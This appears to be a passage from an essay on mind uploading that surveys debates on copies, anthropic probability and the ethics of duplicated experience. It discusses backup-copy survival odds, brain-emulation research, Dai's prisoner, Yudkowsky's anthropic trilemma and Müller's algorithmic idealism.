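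Mazer also thought it unrealistic for every copy to have the same p, and suggested that each copy could draw its own. Each copy's overall chance of deletion is then the average of the distribution, and the result is the same as for a constant p. The table compares these cases with one in which a single failure can destroy every copy. (All the figures are illustrations.)

| Risk to the copies | Chance of losing them all in period n | Chance of surviving forever |
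|---|---|---|
| Constant p of 1/2 | (1/2)^(2^n) | about 0.35 |
| One random p for all copies in each period | 1/(2^n + 1) | about 0.21 |
| A separate random p for each copy | (1/2)^(2^n) | about 0.35 |
| A fixed chance c of a failure that destroys every copy | at least c | 0 |

The last row is the best case for Papaioannou. Even if c is one in a million, the chance of survival drops below half after about 693,000 periods and keeps falling towards zero, however many copies there are.

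Some distributions also make death certain even though no single failure is guaranteed to destroy every copy. Suppose the chance that p is within 1/2^n of 1 shrinks only as fast as 1/n. When p is that close to 1 in period n, there is at least a 25% chance of losing all 2^n copies, so the risk in that period is at least 1/(4n). These risks add up to infinity, so the chance of surviving forever is zero. Mazer was right that the answer depends on the distribution.

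Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, later analysed almost the same problem. They showed that doubling is far more than the friend needs. A fixed number of copies always fails in the end, but there is some chance of surviving forever if the number grows with the logarithm of time, provided it grows fast enough. If each copy has a 1/2 chance of destruction per period, about 34 copies after a million periods would be on a sufficient path. (This figure applies their formula with a logarithm to base 1.5.)

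This matters because no real network could keep doubling. Sandberg and Armstrong pointed out that the speed of light limits growth to the cube of time at most, and that the expansion of the universe eventually stops even that. They also agreed with the substance of Papaioannou's worry. Indefinite survival is impossible if the shared risk to the whole population never falls towards zero, and they expected shared risks to dominate in practice, such as a fault in the system that detects and replaces destroyed copies. Several independent systems would reduce that risk, but they wouldn't help if matter eventually becomes too unstable to store information.

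On 23 April Papaioannou conceded that Mazer had defended his position better, but was still not quite convinced that p wouldn't ruin the model. He also suspected that, even if the model worked, it would account for a shrinking proportion of the worlds in which you remain alive.

This second doubt seems wrong if the model does work. Suppose one branch in a million contains a doubling upload with a 0.35 chance of surviving forever, and in all the others you have a 1% chance of dying each year. After 2,000 years, branches with a living upload would have about 190 times the measure of branches in which you had survived by ordinary luck. These figures, which are again illustrative, count branches. Counting each copy separately, as Finney did, would make the difference vastly greater.

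### What a scan would have to record

All of this assumes that someone could make an upload. In July 2005 Papaioannou questioned whether a brain scan would be enough. He said that even with the state of each of the brain's 10^11 neurons on a hard disk, someone would also need an accurate model of how the neurons work and interact, since each one may connect to hundreds of others.

Mazer hoped that neurons are similar enough that once scientists could simulate one, they could apply the same rules to the rest, using measurements of each cell's shape and of the important molecules at each of its synapses. He thought the scan could leave out the ionic gradients, the differences in charged particles across a cell's membrane that allow it to fire, because anyone who knew how these work in a generic neuron could probably "restart" them. The simulation would also have to include the senses, the muscles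 and the organs that affect hormone levels.

In his reply to Mazer, Papaioannou agreed that emulating a brain should be possible in principle, and that simulating the proteins that maintain the gradients might recover those gradients. He had originally been criticizing web pages that suggested the anatomy of a frozen brain would be enough. He still thought that almost every physical parameter would matter, down to the atomic level, because a slight error might make no visible difference to one neuron and then grow enormously as each neuron triggered others.

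If he was right about this, nobody could use an upload to predict exactly what the original brain would have done. The upload could still be the same person, though. Brains are noisy, and missing a cup of coffee can change someone's day without making them a different person. Errors that all push in the same direction are more worrying. If the model made every inhibitory synapse a little too weak, the upload might have seizures or a different temperament. Mazer's theory can tolerate small errors, because it links moments by similarity.

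Work on fruit flies gives each of them some support. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) describes a 2024 model by Philip Shiu and colleagues that is even more generic than Mazer's. Every neuron has the same electrical properties, and the strength of each connection comes from the fly's connectome, or wiring diagram, multiplied by the same constant throughout the brain. When the model receives simulated sugar signals, its activity matches recordings from real flies reasonably well, according to Schons in *Building Brains on a Computer*. Simple neurons can therefore reproduce some behaviour without a disastrous cascade, although the researchers silenced most of the virtual brain and the model doesn't learn.

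The success may not carry over to people. Mineault notes that wiring is very similar between flies and accounts for much of what a fly's brain does, whereas learning plays a larger part in the mammalian cortex. A human upload would need to retain what the original person had learned. Mineault also notes that a connectome leaves out the exact strength and delay of each synapse and the electrical properties of each neuron, which supports Papaioannou's complaint about relying on anatomy. Mazer had asked for molecular measurements as well. In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) describe a method that can preserve some molecular detail by expanding the tissue and labelling its proteins. They consider it unresolved which biological details an emulation needs.

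Convincing behaviour would not be enough to show that an upload had worked. In *The digital sphinx* (2026), Tuthill and three co-authors connected a worm's wiring diagram to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between them. The fly walked realistically, even though its "brain" belonged to a different animal. Zanichelli and colleagues give a human example, a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary didn't include, it would probably make one up. A true emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

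Nobody has yet uploaded even a fly. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system, which contains more than 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. But the Carboncopies Foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* reported in December 2025 that no brain had a validated working model, even those with only a few hundred neurons. The largest human brain sample imaged in enough detail to see synapses is about one cubic millimetre. Researchers at Fudan University have simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has, but they had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan. Schons thinks the first human emulation will probably arrive in the next few decades.

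## 2006 to 2026: what copies count for in prediction and in ethics

Suppose someone scans Anna and builds two programs from the scan. In one she wakes to an hour of severe pain, and in the other to an hour in a garden. An operator will run the garden program once and the pain program either once or twice. A second run of the pain program would repeat every step of the first. How strongly should Anna expect to wake in pain? How much should she give up to prevent the second run? How much worse would that run make the world?

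The answers to these questions usually rise and fall together for people nobody can copy, but for Anna one can change without the other. She might put her chance of pain at 1/2 with or without the second run, because there are only two experiences to wake to, and still think that two runs contain twice as much suffering as one. Or she might put it at 2/3 with the second run, because three programs are running, and think that an exact repeat makes nothing worse. Without a premise about what matters, a theory of probability is compatible with both positions.

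Mazer's posts cited here give a theory of probability but no rule of value. In September 2007, in the same thread as the exchange between Finney and Dai, he described a case that raises a moral question. He doubted that anyone could simply splice two uploaded minds together, because each brain stores its concepts in its own pattern of connections. If mind B wanted to absorb mind A, B might have to link the two networks more or less at random and relive A's whole life from the beginning, unaware of being anyone but A. If C later absorbed B, C would have to live through B's replay of A as well.

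The lives of the earliest uploads might then play over and over, so a moment that feels like ours could be typical even in a vast future civilisation. Mazer wanted this as a way out of the doomsday argument, but called it "pretty farfetched". Each replay would repeat the pain in A's life, and he didn't discuss whether that would be bad.

### Dai's prisoner

Dai had opened the thread with a case in which what you should expect and what you should do seem to conflict. A mad scientist has uploaded you and trapped you in a simulation. He throws a ten-sided die and asks whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 duplicates of you before you answer. If you answer correctly, he will support your spouse and children. All the simulations are identical and deterministic, so every copy gives the same answer.

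If there is one universe for each result, the universe where the die shows 0 contains 91 copies of you, and each of the other nine contains one. By the ASSA, you should be 0.91 confident that the die landed on 0. Dai would still answer "no", because that answer gets the family supported in nine universes and "yes" does so in only one. He cared about the measure of the universes where the family is supported, which doesn't depend on how many prisoners each universe contains.

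Papaioannou replied that the case is lopsided because the scientist copies the prisoner but not the family. If the scientist copied the family too, "yes" would support 91 families and "no" would support nine. The same goes for a selfish reward that each copy receives separately.

Finney, by contrast, accepted the head count for copies that had grown into different people, but thought you would still answer "no" for your family's sake. People would then ignore the probability even where most of them accept it, so he suspected that the thought experiment was flawed. Dai drew the opposite conclusion, asking "why bother" with the probability if we end up ignoring it.

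A probability of 0.91 is consistent with answering "no". The 91 linked answers win support for only one family, so each copy can take credit for 1/91 of the win. "Yes" is then worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 and "no" is worth 0.09 × 1 = 0.09. This calculation is not Dai's, but it gives the same nine-to-one ratio in favor of "no" that Dai got by counting universes. Someone can accept the ASSA and still bet well. But the number of copies cancels out, which supports Dai's claim that it isn't needed to make the choice.

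Mazer's absolute measure can still be used to answer "which moment am I having?", though it can't guide a choice on its own. It might also be used to weigh outcomes. Dai weighed them by counting universes, but Mazer had no separate count of universes. He could instead say that "no" gives nine times as much absolute measure to moments in which the family has enough to live on. The weights of the family's moments, not the prisoner's, would then guide the choice.

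Mazer did not have to accept the figure of 0.91 either. In 2004 he had suggested that a theory might treat each distinct computation as one observer-moment. All 100 prisoners run the same computation until the scientist reveals the result, so they would share a single moment, and the only remaining question would be what comes next. (Both points are inferences.) Youness Ayaita, replying to Dai, also tied self-sampling to the question "What will I experience next?", but thought that each problem has its own measure and that nobody needs an absolute one.

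The number of copies affects what a bet is worth when each copy keeps its own winnings. In his 2026 slides *Algorithmic idealism*, the physicist Markus Müller presents a bet from a paper he wrote with Caroline Jones. A machine makes many copies of Freya and Wigner and puts one pair in each of many identical laboratories. Someone tosses a fair coin in each laboratory, and if it lands heads, the machine duplicates Freya again but not Wigner. Everyone then wakes and can buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the coin in their laboratory landed heads. Two thirds of the Freyas are in laboratories where it did, but only half of the Wigners are, so the ticket is worth about 67 cents to Freya and 50 cents to Wigner, although both know how the experiment works.

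This reasoning uses the philosopher Adam Elga's principle that copies in similar situations deserve equal credence. Jones and Müller prove that this principle and two others, which they call "probabilistic consistency" and "no update on irrelevant information", can't all hold.

According to the slides, Freya could also be an AI, in which case the experiment would need only today's technology. A developer can start several instances of an AI agent from the same state and offer each one the ticket. The prices they pay would show how they reason about copies. Whether those prices were right would depend on the stakes. Instances that each keep their own winnings are in Freya's position, while instances that work towards one payment to one user are closer to Dai's prisoner.

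### One pain or two?

In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) asked whether two brains in identical states have one experience between them or two, and argued that they have two. He thought this mattered ethically, because if copying a brain in severe pain added no pain, there would seem to be no moral objection to doing it. On his view, Anna's second run adds another hour of pain, although neither hour is longer or more intense. He left open whether two experiences require two people.

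Bostrom also argued that a computer with unreliable parts, or with some degree of parallelism, can have a fractional number of identical experiences. This offers a reply to Finney's 1998 example of variable resistors, because the number of experiences can rise gradually as the resistance does, but it requires accepting that a computer could have, for example, one and a half pains.

Finney's 1998 view that identical runs share one consciousness still has defenders. In the forum discussion *Are multiple uploads equivilant to extra life?*, someone asks whether two identical 100-year simulations of a person are better than one. A commenter uses Finney's example of a thicker computer and adds that of a single simulation that runs at half speed for 200 years. Neither seems better than one ordinary run. Another commenter points out that the second simulation is useful as a backup, but that is no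 reason to think it contains more experience.

These comparisons make the one-experience view attractive for Anna's case. But the view has an unpleasant consequence for anyone who believes, as many on the Everything list did, that everything possible exists. If so, an hour of pain exactly like Anna's already happens somewhere, so even the first run adds no new experience, and neither does hurting an ordinary person. To avoid this conclusion, they need a quantity that can increase even when the experience already exists.

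Measure is an obvious candidate. In *Re: zombie wives*, Mallah (1999) told Levy on 26 August that measure is the amount of consciousness, and that it is proportional to the number of implementations of a computation. He considered value subjective, but wrote that "To a 'good' person, measure does have value." On his view, the second run doubles the measure of Anna's pain, and a good person would presumably want to minimize that measure.

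Combining Mallah's premise with Mazer's measure would give different results under Mazer's 2001 and 2004 views. In 2001 Mazer held that running a simulation several times makes its experience more probable, so the second run would make things worse. Under his 2004 compatibility condition, if only Anna's last moment before the scan leads to the programs, their combined weight equals the weight of that moment. The second run could then add to the pain only by taking weight from the garden.

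People who agree on how much experience there is can still disagree about how bad the second run is. Someone who adds up suffering will say that two hours of pain are twice as bad as one. But a person who cares most about how much any one individual endures could agree with Bostrom that there are two experiences and still think the second run makes little difference, because nobody goes through more than an hour.

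### Making copies to win the lottery

If the number of copies affects what you should expect, you could improve your prospects by making copies. In his 2009 post *The Anthropic Trilemma*, Yudkowsky imagined buying a lottery ticket with a one in a billion chance of winning and arranging for a trillion copies of yourself to wake up if it wins. The copies learn the result and merge back into one person a few seconds later.

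A trillion times one billionth is 1,000, so just after waking there are on average 1,000 winners for every loser. Your chance of finding that you have won is then 99.9% by head count. After the merger there is at most one winner, so your chance by head count returns to one in a billion.

Yudkowsky saw three ways to respond and was reluctant to accept any of them:

- You can make yourself likely to win by planning to copy yourself, which he called having "anthropic psychic powers".
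- You should expect to have won after five seconds and to have lost after fifteen. This breaks ordinary arithmetic, because a winner stays a winner, so the chance of having won after fifteen seconds should be at least 99.9%.
- There is no meaningful sense in which you can expect to wake up as yourself and not as Britney Spears.

In their summary of the post, Miller and Turchin also mention that one could deny that two copies of a computation have more weight than one, or use quantum measure, which this trick cannot inflate.

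Mazer's compatibility condition rules out the second response on the list. All the weight that flows into the trillion winners passes to the merged winner, so the chance of having won is the same at both times. He must either keep that chance at one in a billion throughout or accept some degree of psychic power. His view of L and R favours the latter, since he thought that later copies make the path leading to them more likely. This is an inference, and the size of the effect would depend on F and G. Miller and Turchin describe a related choice between following paths and counting the people at the end. If a machine makes ten copies of you at once, your chance of being any particular one is 0.1. If it makes each copy from the previous one, your chance of being the last is 1 in 1,024.

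Another response is to stop using expectations to make decisions. In the comments on *The Anthropic Trilemma*, one commenter calls anticipation an evolutionary adaptation that will become harmful once minds can copy and merge. The commenter admits a difficulty with this view, since many of our preferences are about what we expect to experience. For example, someone who is going to be tortured in an hour wants to avoid experiencing it, not just for the universe to contain less torture.

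*Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I* gets definite answers by specifying what each copy cares about. In its model, a copy values its own pleasure while it exists and the average pleasure of the remaining copies if it doesn't exist. Such a copy wouldn't give up a chocolate bar now so that one of a trillion copies could have two after a lottery win. This works for bets, but as Yudkowsky said in the comments, he could resolve to care only about the versions of himself who win and would still wake up and see the losing numbers. Similarly, Anna can decide that only the woman in the garden counts as her future, but there will still be a woman in pain who remembers making that decision.

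### Müller's theory

Müller wants to answer "What will I see next?" from the observer's present state alone. Müller (2019), in *Law without law*, a paper that appeared in a journal in 2020, represents that state as a finite string of bits, x, which includes memories the observer isn't conscious of. The next state adds one bit, b, with probability:

P(b|x) = P(xb)/P(x)

P is algorithmic probability, which is roughly the chance that a universal computer will print a string beginning that way if its program comes from coin tosses. As in Finney's measure, shorter programs count for more. If the shortest program that continues x with a 0 is ten bits shorter than the shortest one that continues it with a 1, then 0 is about 1,000 times as likely. (This illustration ignores longer programs.)

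Müller proves, without assuming a world outside the observer, that observers will in the long run see what looks like an external world with simple probabilistic laws. The intuition is that the easiest way to generate a long and orderly set of memories is with a program that simulates a world and reads the observer's state out of it, and the same program then generates what comes next. Müller's derivation of physics doesn't need a theory of consciousness, unlike the one Mazer hoped for.

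On this theory, the number of copies is irrelevant to what someone should expect to see. Müller imagines Bob, who lives on a planet in an enormous universe where random fluctuations have produced 10^90 exact duplicates of his brain, each about to see something bizarre. If Bob went by the number of copies, he would expect to see something bizarre too. Müller says he should expect life on the planet to go on, because that outcome has the simpler explanation. A program that searches the universe for random brains is extremely unlikely to produce Bob's state unless it already contains a full description of that state.

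So a second run of the pain program would not in itself make Anna more likely to wake in pain. But Müller can't tell her how likely that is, because P depends on the choice of universal computer, and he counts a result as a prediction only if it holds for every choice. For a single bit, different choices can give almost completely different probabilities. In the paper *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) also questions the idea of giving every copy an equal chance. He asks what that would mean if there were infinitely many copies, each slightly less like the original than the one before.

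Müller's formula has the same form as the one Mitra offered Mazer in 2004, P(S')/P(S). It gives the relative measure directly, without a similarity function. It does not give Mazer an absolute measure from which to draw a moment at random, because the probabilities of all strings of a given length add up to 1, and so the total over all lengths is infinite. Müller also accepts a different P for every universal computer, whereas Mazer wanted a single solution. The published version of Müller's *Law without law* cites Marchal, but that is not evidence that Müller knew of Mazer's proposal.

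The theory is unfinished. McQueen and Müller (2026) debate it in *Realism about the external world*, with McQueen defending an external world. They call its bit-string version preliminary because it assumes that observers never forget anything. Each state then has only one possible predecessor, so this version can't describe Yudkowsky's trillion winners merging into one. Sienicki (2024), in *Algorithmic Idealism I*, an assessment revised in August 2026, adds that duplicating information does not by itself settle personal identity, and that Müller's claims about simulations depend on accepting his theory.

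Those claims include moral ones. Müller says that starting a simulation does not bring an observer into existence and that stopping it does not kill one. He then considers Alice, a simulated guinea pig who is happily eating cabbage but whom the program is about to put through a painful medical procedure. In his view, what matters for Alice is her own probability of suffering next, and whether running the simulation affects it.

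Müller thinks running a simulation of Alice has no effect on her if the simulation is closed, meaning that it takes in nothing from outside except random bits. A very simple Alice is what he calls a probabilistic zombie, whose behaviour on the screen does not match what any observer is actually likely to experience. A more complex Alice may well suffer, but only because a simple program that leads to her suffering exists mathematically, whether or not anyone runs it. He compares running it to watching a documentary about a war. If the programmers intervene or talk to Alice, the simulation is open, so their choices help determine what happens to her, and hurting her is a real wrong.

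If Anna's program counts as closed, neither run of her pain does any harm, not even the first. The program fits the definition because it needs no input once it starts. But it contains a scan of a brain that developed in our world, and the shortest description of that scan probably includes our world, with the operator in it. If so, one can infer from Müller's reasoning that the operator's choice might affect what Anna goes through, as it would in an open simulation. Wrongly treating the program as harmless is also a much worse mistake than wrongly treating it as harmful, since it may put Anna through an hour of severe pain, while the other mistake only loses the operator an experiment.
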